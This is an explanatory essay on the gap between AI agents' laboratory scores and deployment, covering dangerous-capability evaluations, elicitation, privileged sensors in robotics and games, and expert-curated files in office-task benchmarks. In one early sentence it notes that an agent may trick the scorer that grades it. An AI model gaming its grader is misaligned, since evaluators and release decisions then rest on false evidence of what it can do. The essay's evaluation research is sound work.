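# Why AI agents' laboratory results fail to carry over to deployment, and what this means for dangerous-capability evaluations

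## What a capability result says, and how the laboratory can differ from deployment

An AI agent is a system that acts over many steps through sensors, tools or software, rather than giving one answer. Companies, governments and independent researchers test agents before release. Some tests check whether an agent is good enough to use or sell. Others, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether a model could do something seriously harmful, or help someone do it, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Release decisions depend partly on the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological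 weapons. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in the real world.

A programming experiment from early 2026 shows how much a success can depend on its setting. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions for a processor, that could build the Linux operating system. The agents worked without supervision, but Carlini put most of his effort into their tests and feedback. When the agents first tried to compile the core of Linux, they got stuck because each one hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler,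 so any failure had to come from the files their compiler had handled. This let each agent work on a different bug, and eventually their compiler handled all the files. A team writing the first compiler for a new language would have no established compiler to use this way.

### Six things behind one number

A test score estimates a conditional probability:

$$P(\text{success} \mid M, I, A, E, B, S)$$

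$M$ is the model, $I$ the information it receives, $A$ the actions open to it and $E$ the environment. $B$ is the effort spent: attempts, tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and the scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a loop in which to act. $S$ is the scorer, the program or person that decides what counts as success. Strictly, the scorer fixes the meaning of "success" instead of conditioning it, but listing it with the others makes it harder to forget. Carlini's experiment fills in the terms like this:

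| Term | In the compiler experiment | What another user might have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | The same model |
| Information | Good test suites, comparison with GCC, no internet | Sparse tests and no reference program |
| Actions | Editing and running code with permission checks off | An employer's access rules |
| Environment | Isolated containers and a fixed target | A codebase that colleagues keep changing |
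| Effort | Nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, just under $20,000 | A few sessions and a small budget |
| Scorer | Tests pass and real programs compile | Engineers who also want fast, readable code |

The last row matters even within the experiment. Carlini reported that the compiler had a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites, but that the code it produced ran less efficiently than code from GCC with all optimizations turned off.

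Deployment can change any of the last five terms while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. If the change alters the probability of success, the score does not transfer. Sometimes a small change is enough. *τ*-Bench, for example, tests customer-service agents on shoppers simulated by a second language model. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reviews work by Seshadri and colleagues, who compared such simulated shoppers with real people in four countries. Swapping one simulator for another changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators underestimated agents' success with real people on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones, so no single correction factor would correct the scores.

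Published papers often omit the test settings readers need to interpret a capability result. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that without such details, a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about "a testing configuration".

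### What the laboratory supplies

An agent's affordances are what its setting lets it observe and do: its tools, access, permissions, resources and starting position. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues separate affordances from the system that uses them. They say a system has an absolute capability if it could show a behavior under some set of affordances, a contextual capability if it can show the behavior with the affordances it has now, and a reachable capability if it can do so with its current affordances and any others it could obtain for itself. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Adding them is a reachable capability because the model can find an online calculator, but it would fail if its browser were blocked.

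Agents in the laboratory may also receive privileged information, meaning facts about the state of the world that they would not have in deployment. In some trials, for instance, OpenAI's robot hand for solving a Rubik's Cube received readings from sensors inside the cube. Whether a fact is privileged depends on which deployment the evaluator has in mind. A map of a company's network is privileged if the evaluator is worried about a stranger on the internet, but not if the evaluator is worried about an employee.

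Oracle information is privileged information about the solution, such as a hint, the location of a fault or the known answer. GCC supplied this to Carlini's agents by narrowing down which files exposed the bug. A model can also carry oracle information in its weights if its training data included the test's answers, which researchers call contamination.

A curated environment is a test setting whose materials, tasks or obstacles the builders selected or simplified. A common example is the cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing and measuring attacks. Some curation is hard to avoid, since a test needs a beginning, an end and something to score. But it becomes a problem when it removes the part of the job that would have stopped the agent.

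None of these terms has a fully settled meaning. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what an agent is, and recommended asking what a system can do instead of whether it counts as an agent. Many writers use "harness" to mean scaffold, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the two as separate parts of an agent. The six terms also overlap. For example, a new scaffold may bring new tools, which changes the actions open to the agent as well as the effort behind it.

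### Did it, could do it, will do harm

If an evaluator announces that an agent broke into a simulated company network, people who repeat the news tend to treat three separate claims as one: the agent did this in the test, it could do this in deployment, and harm will follow.

Logs can show whether a model completed a task in a test, provided the agent did not trick the scorer. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) treat such a success as a lower bound, meaning the system can do at least this much, but they are careful about how far that bound extends. If a model answers 60% of the security questions in a standard set, an evaluator can expect a similar score on further questions from that set. Real intrusions are not drawn from the set, so predicting performance on them requires assuming that the questions are a good proxy.

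To show that the model could do it in deployment, an evaluator has to match the other five terms to real use, or know how the mismatches affect the result. Testing in the real setting is the most direct way. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store, which required completing Apple's forms and passing its actual review. The agent succeeded for about $1,000, with one human intervention after it forgot where to find some credentials. This removes most of the doubt about the environment and the scorer, but it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues warn that one success can show that a task is feasible without showing much about a typical attempt.

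Harm needs more than capability. A rough decomposition for a single opportunity is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{success})$$

A capability test helps estimate only the middle factor, whether an attempt succeeds, and only after evaluators allow for the differences between test and deployment. Whether anyone attempts the task depends on people's motives, on safeguards and, for an agent acting on its own, on its propensity (its tendency to use an ability it has). Whether success does damage depends on the target and its defenders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that completing a task is weak evidence of when a system will attempt it, how reliably it will succeed or whether its deployment permits the feared consequences.

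Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. A model can complete a dangerous task and still give no uplift to someone who could do it equally well with a search engine.

### Two gaps that can point in opposite directions

Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance, through prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning (further training, often on examples of the task) or more computation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance obtained in a test and the best that a relevant actor could obtain from the same model. Fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly into the six-part notation because it changes the weights, but it belongs under effort because an actor can do it to a model they already have.

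A prompt meant to elicit a capability can give away the answer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes, as one criterion for a sound test, a prompt that reveals capability "without artificially inflating or suppressing it". It seems fair to advise an agent on how to search any program for bugs, but not to tell it to look at line 212. A workable rule is to ask whether the relevant actor could have written the prompt without already knowing the solution.

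The transfer gap is the difference between a model's success in the test and its success at the same kind of task in deployment. It is a special case of what social scientists call external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes external validity as whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes.

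Some invented numbers keep the gaps apart. An agent completes 40% of the tasks in a test. A more skilled team takes the same model, keeps the information, permitted actions, environment and scorer as they were, and reaches 60% with a better scaffold and more attempts. Meanwhile an ordinary customer deploys the original agent and finds that it completes 25% of similar tasks. Subtracting the test score each time gives

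$$\text{elicitation gap} = 60 - 40 = +20 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{transfer gap} = 25 - 40 = -15 \text{ points}$$

The 40% figure is lower than what the model can achieve under test conditions and higher than what the customer will get.

Combining these figures does not reliably predict how the skilled team would do in the field. Adding both gaps to the test score gives 45%, while shrinking the 60% in the same proportion as the original score gives 37.5%. The better scaffold's advantage may vanish in the field if it comes from exploiting the test's tidy files, or grow if it comes from recovering from mistakes, because more goes wrong there. Finding out would require a field trial of the improved agent. The transfer gap can also be positive. If the test had blocked the internet and the customer had allowed it, the original agent might have completed 55% of the customer's tasks.

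Both gaps appear in a study of real programming agents. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from public software projects, with an automated grader that tests each proposed fix. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared the grader's scores with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes written by AI, without being told who had written what. They also reviewed human fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR scaled the scores to that baseline. After scaling, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score. Some rejected fixes were badly written, while others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

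The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise. METR thought better prompting could probably resolve many of the complaints, and it did not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. So the size of the negative transfer gap is known, but METR did not measure the elicitation gap. Epoch AI, the research group whose agent runs METR had used, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores improved significantly after it overhauled its scaffolding, environments and token limits in February 2026. This hints that elicitation effort mattered, but the whole rise cannot be attributed to elicitation because the environments changed too.

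The METR figures describe agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the benchmark is also dated. OpenAI, which introduced SWE-bench Verified, said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended a different test.

### Why a buyer and a safety evaluator fear opposite errors

A company choosing an agent to handle refunds wants to know how it will do on an ordinary day, with the company's own customers and budget. If the agent's score is too high, the company loses money. This worry is behind the comparison Tabassi and colleagues draw with the Wright brothers, in which agents give impressive demonstrations under controlled conditions but fall well short of the reliability that sustained use requires. If the score is too low, the company misses a good product, which is seldom a disaster.

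For a safety evaluator, the worse mistake is usually a score that is too low, because it can lead to a model's release before someone else gets more out of it. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) therefore aimed to measure the full capabilities that plausible further enhancement would make accessible, not just those of the model as it stood. A companion METR report (2024) suggested adding a safety margin as well, since the developer might improve the model before the next round of tests, or outsiders might steal its weights and improve it themselves. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues more generally that a developer's evaluation is a lower bound on what a model can do, because capability is "elicited, not intrinsic".

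A success rate that is too low for commercial use can still be high enough for an attacker. An agent that succeeds on 2% of attempts is too unreliable to process refunds. But an attacker who can use it to make 100 independent attempts, and loses nothing by failing, has a chance of $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once.

That calculation makes its own assumptions about deployment. Real targets may lock an account or call in a security team after the third failure, and attempts by the same model on the same target tend to fail for the same reason. A safety evaluator who ignores the transfer gap can therefore overstate a danger. This also does harm, because it can hold back a useful model or lead defenders to guard against an attack that nobody could carry out.

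## Privileged sensors in robots and game-playing agents

Robotics is a good field for measuring the transfer gap because researchers can remove one sensor, leave most of the system unchanged and repeat the trial. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2019 robot hand, which turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube with its fingers. Other robots have since done better, but OpenAI published the result of every trial, both with a cube full of sensors and with a nearly ordinary one, so readers can estimate how much the sensors contributed.

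### A hand in a cage

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-fingered robot hand inside a cage. Three cameras filmed it from the left, the right and above. A motion capture system outside the hand located the fingers in three dimensions by tracking small lights on each fingertip. One neural network estimated the cube's position and orientation from the camera images, and another, the control network, chose the finger movements. Both had learned entirely in simulation.

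The control network also needed the angle of each of the cube's six faces. These angles were hard to read from camera images because the hand hides part of the cube and a plain center sticker looks the same after every quarter turn. For most experiments, the researchers used a Giiker cube, a toy with built-in sensors and a Bluetooth radio. The retail version registers only quarter turns, so they replaced some of its internal parts so that it could track angles to within about 5 degrees. The modified cube, which they called a stepping stone, let them work on the finger movements before the vision network was ready and kept vision errors from obscuring what the fingers could do.

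An existing program, the Kociemba solver, worked out how to solve the puzzle, rather than the neural networks. It took the state of the cube and produced a list of moves. The hand then had to carry them out using quarter turns of the top face and flips of the whole cube that brought a different face to the top.

In the main test, each version of the control network had ten trials with the same randomly drawn scramble. The researchers started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which they argued was as hard as solving it and easier to set up correctly. The full sequence had 43 steps (26 rotations and 17 flips). A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or went 128 seconds without completing a step. The best network completed all 43 steps in two of its ten trials, and at least the first 22 in six. OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019),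 reported these results as success rates of 20% for a cube that needs 26 rotations and 60% for one that needs 15.

The longer test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because almost any cube a person hands to the robot can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns. Akkaya and colleagues note that only about three arrangements of the cube need that many.

### Taking the sensors away

The researchers also ran their best control network without the sensor cube. They took a regular Rubik's Cube, cut one corner out of each center sticker so that the cameras could see which way a face had turned, and got the face angles from the vision network.

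| Ten trials each | Sensor cube | Cameras only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average steps completed | 26.8 | 12.8 |
| Trials with at least 22 steps | 6 | 2 |
| Trials with at least 43 steps | 2 | 0 |
| Steps in each trial | 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13, 5 | 31, 25, 21, 18, 17, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

With so few trials, some of these comparisons are weak. If the sensors made no difference, both of the full successes in the twenty trials would fall in the sensor-cube group about a quarter of the time. The step counts are better evidence, since their averages differ by 14 steps, about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference. The cubes also differed. Rubik's Cubes vary in how easily they turn when a face is slightly out of line, so friction or stiffness may account for part of the drop.

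Sensing is still the most likely main cause. On real images, the researchers' best vision network misjudged the angle of the top face by about 14 degrees on average, compared with about 6 degrees for the sensor cube. A misaligned face locks its neighbors, so a controller given the wrong angle can try to turn a face that cannot move.

In the camera-only trials, the hand was still in its cage, the cameras were in fixed positions and the motion capture system still located the fingertips. A robot in someone's kitchen would have none of these aids. The drop from 26.8 steps to 12.8 therefore reflects the loss of only one privileged sensor, and the full transfer gap would probably be larger.

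Other results in the same paper show how much a robot's score can depend on details of its physical setup. The team's earlier control network, which turned a solid block to a series of target orientations, averaged 18.8 targets in a row in its original setup. The same network averaged 4.0 after the researchers enlarged the cage and modified the hand. They could only presume that these changes caused the drop.

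Scores in simulation were an even poorer guide. To prepare networks for the real hand, the researchers varied the simulated physics during training, including the object's size and weight and the friction of the fingers. One network trained on variations chosen by people, and another trained for the same time on variations that an algorithm widened as the network improved. On the block task, the two networks averaged 42.5 and 40.5 targets respectively in simulation, but 2.7 and 13.3 on the robot. A vision network trained without any such variation misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees in real images.

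VentureBeat, a technology news site, nevertheless reported that OpenAI had moved its model to a real hand "without sacrificing accuracy or robustness". The same article mentions a system from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong that solved the cube in about 90% of 1,400 trials. Those trials were all simulated, whereas OpenAI's 20% came from a real hand, so the two rates don't show which system would work better on a robot.

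The hand tolerated some disturbances. It still managed several rotations and flips when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a plush giraffe, though they did not measure how much worse it did.

### The argument over "solving"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, called OpenAI's announcement misleading. According to Wiltz (2019), *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, his main objection was that the hand had not learned to solve the puzzle, because a conventional algorithm supplied the moves. Marcus also pointed to the 20% success rate on the hardest cubes, the lack of evidence that the skill extended to other objects, and the modifications to the hand and the cube. He thought the work was impressive and suggested a title about "manipulating" a Rubik's Cube instead.

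Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism", The Next Web reported. Wojciech Zaremba, the head of OpenAI's robotics team, acknowledged that the results were weaker without sensors in the cube. He said the limit was the vision system, which should be improvable. Marcus then wrote that the success rate on the full scramble without those sensors was zero, which Zaremba denied.

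Marcus had the published figure right, since none of the ten camera-only trials reached 43 steps. But zero out of ten is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so the trials did not show that the hand was incapable of a full solution with cameras alone. In its announcement, OpenAI disclosed the solver and listed the sensor cube among its prototypes, but it gave the 60% and 20% rates without saying which cube had produced them, and it left out the camera-only rates.

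The solver matters less for deployment than the sensors do. A robot in the field could run the Kociemba solver on its own computer, but an ordinary cube cannot transmit its face angles as the test cube did. As one Reddit commenter quoted by Wiltz noted, OpenAI had shown that manipulation "would have worked" if vision was working. This conditional result is useful to an engineer, who can conclude that better cameras or vision software would help sooner than better fingers. It is misleading only when someone repeats it without the condition. *Benchmarking Robot Manipulation with the Rubik's Cube* (2022) reports the sensors in the cube, the array of cameras and the 20% success rate together in just a few sentences.

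### Why more information cannot hurt an optimal agent

There is a general reason to expect privileged sensors to raise scores. In a fully observed decision problem, known as a Markov decision process, the agent sees the complete state, $s$, before choosing an action, $a$. In a partially observed one, it sees only signals that depend on the state, such as camera images, so it has to act on its history, $h$, which is everything it has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from the available information, and its value, $V$, is the average total reward it earns.

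Suppose the agent now receives an extra observation, $x$, at every step. It can still follow any policy it could follow before, simply by ignoring $x$. So the old set of policies, $\Pi_h$, lies inside the new set, $\Pi_{h,x}$, and the best policy in the larger set is at least as good:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{h,x}} V(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_h} V(\pi)$$

A single decision shows where the gain comes from. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Then

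$$\mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\Big[\max_a Q(s,a)\Big] \;\geq\; \max_a \, \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

On the left, the agent sees the state and picks the best action for it, while on the right, it has to pick one action for all the states that fit its history. For example, a face of the cube might be either free or locked, with equal probability. Pushing works only if the face is free, and realigning its neighbors works only if it is locked. An agent with a perfect sensor always succeeds, one with no sensor succeeds half the time, and one whose camera is right 80% of the time succeeds 80% of the time. If pushing worked in both cases, the sensor would not improve the agent's success rate.

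The inequality is guaranteed only if the extra observation carries no penalty and leaves the world unchanged. That condition fails if the sensor makes the cube stiffer, or if an opponent finds out about the sensor and plays differently. The inequality also applies only to the best possible policy, and real agents fall short of that. Training can lead a neural network to rely on an irrelevant input, and a language model may miss the one important line in a long printout. Giving an agent privileged information will usually raise its score, but an evaluator has to run the test without that information to find out by how much.

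### How small sensing errors add up

A sensor's contribution grows with the length of the task. If a hand must complete 43 steps in a row, each with the same independent chance of success, then a 20% success rate overall means that each step succeeds with probability $0.2^{1/43}$, or about 96.3%. Now add a 2% chance at every step that a sensing failure ruins the trial:

$$0.20 \times 0.98^{43} \approx 0.20 \times 0.42 \approx 0.08$$

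A fault that would be hard to notice on any one step has cut the success rate from 20% to about 8%. At that rate, a team running ten trials would have about a 42% chance of seeing no full success.

OpenAI's trial records suggest a larger effect than this. In ten trials with the sensor cube, the best network completed 268 steps and failed 8 times; the other two trials reached the 50-step limit. With cameras alone, it completed 128 steps and failed 10 times. Those failure rates, about 2.9% and 7.2% per step, would produce success rates of roughly 28% and 4% over 43 steps. The calculation is crude because the failure rate was not constant. Half of the camera-only trials ended within the first five steps, and OpenAI reported that the network was generally most likely to fail early on, while it was still adapting to the physical cube.

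Multiplying the steps' success rates together also assumes that one failure ends the attempt. A robot that can notice and repair its mistakes does much better. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that their robot hand solved ten of ten scrambled cubes, in an average of 137 seconds. These were smaller 2×2×2 cubes, and the robot could put a cube down on a table to change its grip, so the result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Across the ten solutions, 181 of 185 planned quarter turns succeeded. If each failed turn had ended the attempt, a typical solution of 18 or 19 turns would have succeeded about two times in three. But the system checked the cube after each sequence of turns and planned new moves if something had gone wrong.

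Those checks depended on privileged sensing. Several cameras tracked coded markers on the cube to reconstruct the position of every piece. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one hand and a marked cube, and propose trying unmarked objects next. Finger control had improved a great deal in the seven years since OpenAI's hand, but this robot still needed the markers to locate the pieces.

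### Privileged information in training

Developers can also train a robot with privileged information and then withhold that information in the test. A common method is asymmetric actor-critic learning, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts how well the rest of the trial will go. The training algorithm uses the critic's predictions to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The robot needs only the actor after training, so developers can give the critic facts that only a simulator could provide.

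Akkaya and colleagues trained their networks this way. On the block task, the actor received 30 numbers giving the target orientation and noisy estimates of the fingertip and block positions. The critic received those and 148 more, including the exact positions and velocities of everything in the simulation. The real robot ran without the extra 148, so they did not inflate its score.

Privileged information can also come from the future. Liang and colleagues recorded people operating their robot hand by remote control, then trained a network to predict, from each moment of a recording, how the contact forces, the turning face and the fingers would change over the next second. The recordings supplied the correct answers. Before testing, they removed the part of the network that made these predictions, so the robot acted on its current readings. The extra training raised its success on single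 turns from 92.7% to 99.0%, over 300 attempts with each version.

Both methods are legitimate, because the test score reflects only the information the robot has when it acts. An evaluator therefore needs to check which inputs the robot receives at test time. Training affects the score's validity mainly when it included details of the test itself, such as the exact scramble or the layout of a room, because the robot may then have memorized something that will be different in deployment.

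### When a student cannot copy its teacher

Privileged training has a limit, which is easiest to see in teacher-student learning. Developers first train a teacher policy that sees the simulator's complete state. They then train a student, which receives only what the real robot's sensors would provide, to imitate the teacher's actions. If the student learns to imitate perfectly, its behavior is an average over the states that fit its history:

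$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)$$

A student that cannot tell some states apart can still copy its teacher well if the teacher would do the same thing in all of them. Otherwise the student mixes actions meant for different situations. For example, a teacher might steer a drone left or right around a wall, depending on which side has a gap. A student that cannot yet see the gap, and that learns by minimizing its average steering error, will average left and right and fly straight into the wall.

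The student may also need to do something the teacher never does. Suppose a robot has to open one of two drawers. It gains 10 points for opening the correct drawer, loses 10 for opening the wrong one, and loses 1 for looking inside first. The teacher's input includes which drawer is correct, so it opens that one and scores 10. A student that copies the teacher chooses at random and averages 0. The student's best policy is to look first and score 9, but it has no example of looking to copy.

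Memory can close this gap if the student's own experience reveals the missing fact. Akkaya and colleagues found signs of this in their control network, which had a memory but no direct reading of the cube's size or weight. They tried to predict from its memory whether a simulated cube was larger than average. Their accuracy was little better than chance at the start of a trial but rose above 80% within ten seconds. For weight, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because weight mattered less for the task. A student could therefore learn a grip suited to large cubes from a teacher that sees the cube's size, because the student can estimate the size after a few seconds of handling. In the drawer example, memory would help only if the student looked inside a drawer.

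### Drone racing moves its sensors on board

Drone racing developers have largely stopped relying on privileged sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) built on earlier work with small neural networks that send commands directly to a drone's motors. Until then, such networks had needed very accurate position readings from an external motion capture system, so they could fly a drone only in a room with tracking cameras on the walls.

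Swift, a racing drone that its developers described in 2023, had already raced without motion capture. In 2022 it beat champion human pilots on an indoor track using only onboard cameras and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Its developers had used motion capture beforehand to train a model that accounted for errors in the drone's perception, which was a legitimate use of privileged information in training.

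The organizers of a 2025 drone race in Abu Dhabi banned external aids at every stage, including preparation. They allowed one forward-facing camera and an inertial unit, which *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes as an intentional limitation to test the drones' perception. Bahnam and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology, won the main time trial and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, with speeds of up to 100 km/h. Without motion capture to check their camera's alignment, they compared where the gates appeared in its images with where they should have appeared based on the drone's estimated position.

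The earlier motor-control networks could fly only in the laboratory, but that changed much sooner than anyone who dismissed them as tricks would have expected. Motion capture had let researchers solve the control problem first. Once others had solved enough of the sensing problem, the two solutions worked together.

The controllers still lost some reliability when they moved from simulation to the real track. All the Delft team's controllers finished about 90% of their simulated flights. The most cautious one did nearly as well in reality, finishing 88% of 43 flights, but the one that won the time trial finished only five out of seven. Seven flights are too few to establish a drop, since a controller with a true success rate of 90% would finish five or fewer about 15% of the time. The two crashes happened because violent maneuvers pushed the accelerometer past its limit, and its false readings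 threw off the drone's estimate of its own position. The team then changed the software to replace those readings with predictions from a model of the drone's motion, and the controller finished all three flights with that correction. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulation predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it did not accurately reproduce the errors in estimating position from camera images.

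The winning drone also relied on a map of the gates, and it used their known size and rectangular shape to work out where it was. Human pilots can adapt to gates of another shape without training. The drone could not detect other aircraft, which made no difference in the time trial, but in a race with four autonomous drones it flew into another team's drone and came third. A map is fair in a race where everyone can learn the course, but a drone searching a damaged building would have no map or gates to help it locate itself.

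### Reading a game's memory

A software agent can have privileged sensors too. In May 2025, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game from the 1990s, using a scaffold built by Joel Zhang, a developer who did not work for Google. The game ran in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. Zhang's software read the emulator's memory and gave the model details such as its character's location and which squares it could walk on. A human player has to work these out from the screen. These details described the state of the game, whereas a walkthrough would have been oracle information.

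According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), the model did well on tests with real-world images but struggled to use the raw pixels of the game's screen, so the software turned the necessary information into text. Like the sensors in OpenAI's cube, the memory reader took over a part of perception that the agent did badly, which let the agent's other abilities show. The model took about 813 hours to complete the game the first time, and about half as long the second time, after Zhang had settled on a final version of the scaffold. Neither run shows how far the model would have got with screenshots alone.

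Viewers compared Gemini's progress with that of Anthropic's Claude, which was playing the nearly identical *Pokémon Red*. Zhang asked them not to treat the games as a benchmark, because the two models' scaffolds gave them different tools and information.

Whether access to the game's memory inflates the result depends on what the result is used to show. It is fair evidence that the model could pursue a goal over hundreds of hours when software described its surroundings, but poor evidence that the model could use an unfamiliar program by looking at a screen. Agents that use websites raise the same question. The code behind a web page often labels every button, and an agent that reads those labels may do well until it has to work through a remote desktop that sends only an image. An evaluator can measure how much the labels help by giving the agent the same tasks twice, once with the labels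 and once with screenshots alone, much as OpenAI tested one control network with two cubes.

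## Curated files, cases and tasks

Many tests of office work give the agent a folder that already contains the right files, the equivalent of a sensor inside the cube. Whoever writes the task also picks the documents needed to do it. A new employee with the same job gets a login to a shared drive and has to find those documents.

Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured how much this selection adds to a score. They changed only the files that an agent received.

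### A company built before its tasks

Hua and Lian took historical data donated by a real pharmaceutical company, removed identifying details and rebuilt it as a simulated company called PharmaCo. Before each test, they fixed the version of the company's files, the date and the employee's "seat", meaning the job and permissions given to the agent. These settings determined everything the agent could see, and the researchers added a task only after fixing them. Each seat gave access to hundreds of files, with 775 for staff in quality control and in manufacturing science.

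Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on real events at the company, such as an audit after a change of supplier. Each expert also built a separate environment for every task by choosing from the files that the employee could see. They could not summarize, rename or reorganize anything. The median number of files chosen was nine, and in the four tasks where the employee could see 775 files, the experts chose about 1% of them.

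The researchers tested agents running Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent attempted each of the eight tasks four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's selection, for a total of 192 runs. The instructions, permissions, grader and computing budget stayed the same. The tasks had 72 criteria in total for whether the work was ready for sign-off, and a language model graded most of them without knowing which files the agent had received. Human experts rechecked 240 of the scores and agreed with 93.8%. The researchers also used the logs to check whether the agent had opened the evidence that each criterion required, and did not count seeing a file's name in a list as opening it.

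| | Everything the employee could see | Files chosen by an expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Evidence found | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed once the agent had found the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |
| Tool calls before first finding the evidence | 12.1 | 7.8 |

Choosing the files raised the pass rate by 8.7 percentage points. With only eight tasks, the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points, so the average effect is fairly certain to be positive, but its size is uncertain.

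### Where the lost points went

An agent can fail because it never finds the evidence, or because it finds the evidence and then uses it badly. Let $F$ mean that the agent found the evidence. The pass rate is then

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(F)\,P(\text{pass} \mid F) + P(\text{not } F)\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } F)$$

The last term is not zero, because agents sometimes passed a criterion by another route. The raw counts, leaving out the few cases in which the logs were unclear, give

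$$\text{all files: } 0.729 \times 0.842 + 0.271 \times 0.232 \approx 0.68$$

$$\text{chosen files: } 0.904 \times 0.827 + 0.096 \times 0.222 \approx 0.77$$

Now suppose that agents with access to all the files had found the evidence as often as agents with the chosen files, but had otherwise performed as they really did:

$$0.904 \times 0.842 + 0.096 \times 0.232 \approx 0.78$$

Hua and Lian's more precise figure is 78.4%, slightly above the 76.9% that agents achieved with the chosen files. So by this accounting, worse search explains the whole loss.

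The calculation assumes that agents could have used the evidence they missed as easily as the evidence they found. If the documents that are hardest to find also tend to be the hardest to interpret, 78.4% is too high, and some of the loss is due to reasoning. Hua and Lian therefore present the pass rates after agents find evidence as descriptive.

The result is still informative because it counts against another plausible explanation. Earlier experiments, mostly with artificial distractions, had found that irrelevant text makes language models perform worse even when the necessary facts are in front of them. If that had been the main problem at PharmaCo, agents with hundreds of files would have done worse even after opening the right ones, but on average they did not.

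A customer who attaches the relevant documents to each request should use the 76.7% score, while one who gives the agent a login and a deadline should use the 68.0%. The second customer could probably close some of the gap without changing the model, by adding a better search tool or an index of where the company keeps its files.

Giving the agents files chosen by experts, instead of every file, also cut Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 from 14.2 points to 7.7. Opus's pass rate on the criteria rose from 79.5% to 85.8%, while Grok's rose from 65.3% to 78.1%. Much of Opus's original lead seems to have come from being better at finding evidence, which a conventional benchmark would not have measured. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this explanation less well. The experts' selections raised its rate of finding evidence by 22.3 points, the most of the three, but its pass rate by only 6.9.

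### When an expert leaves out too much

Agents did better with the experts' files in seven of the eight tasks. The biggest gain was in the supplier audit, where the pass rate rose from 59.4% to 86.5%. But in a task called "validation defense", the pass rate fell from 78.7% to 65.7%, and the agents did worse with both experts' selections.

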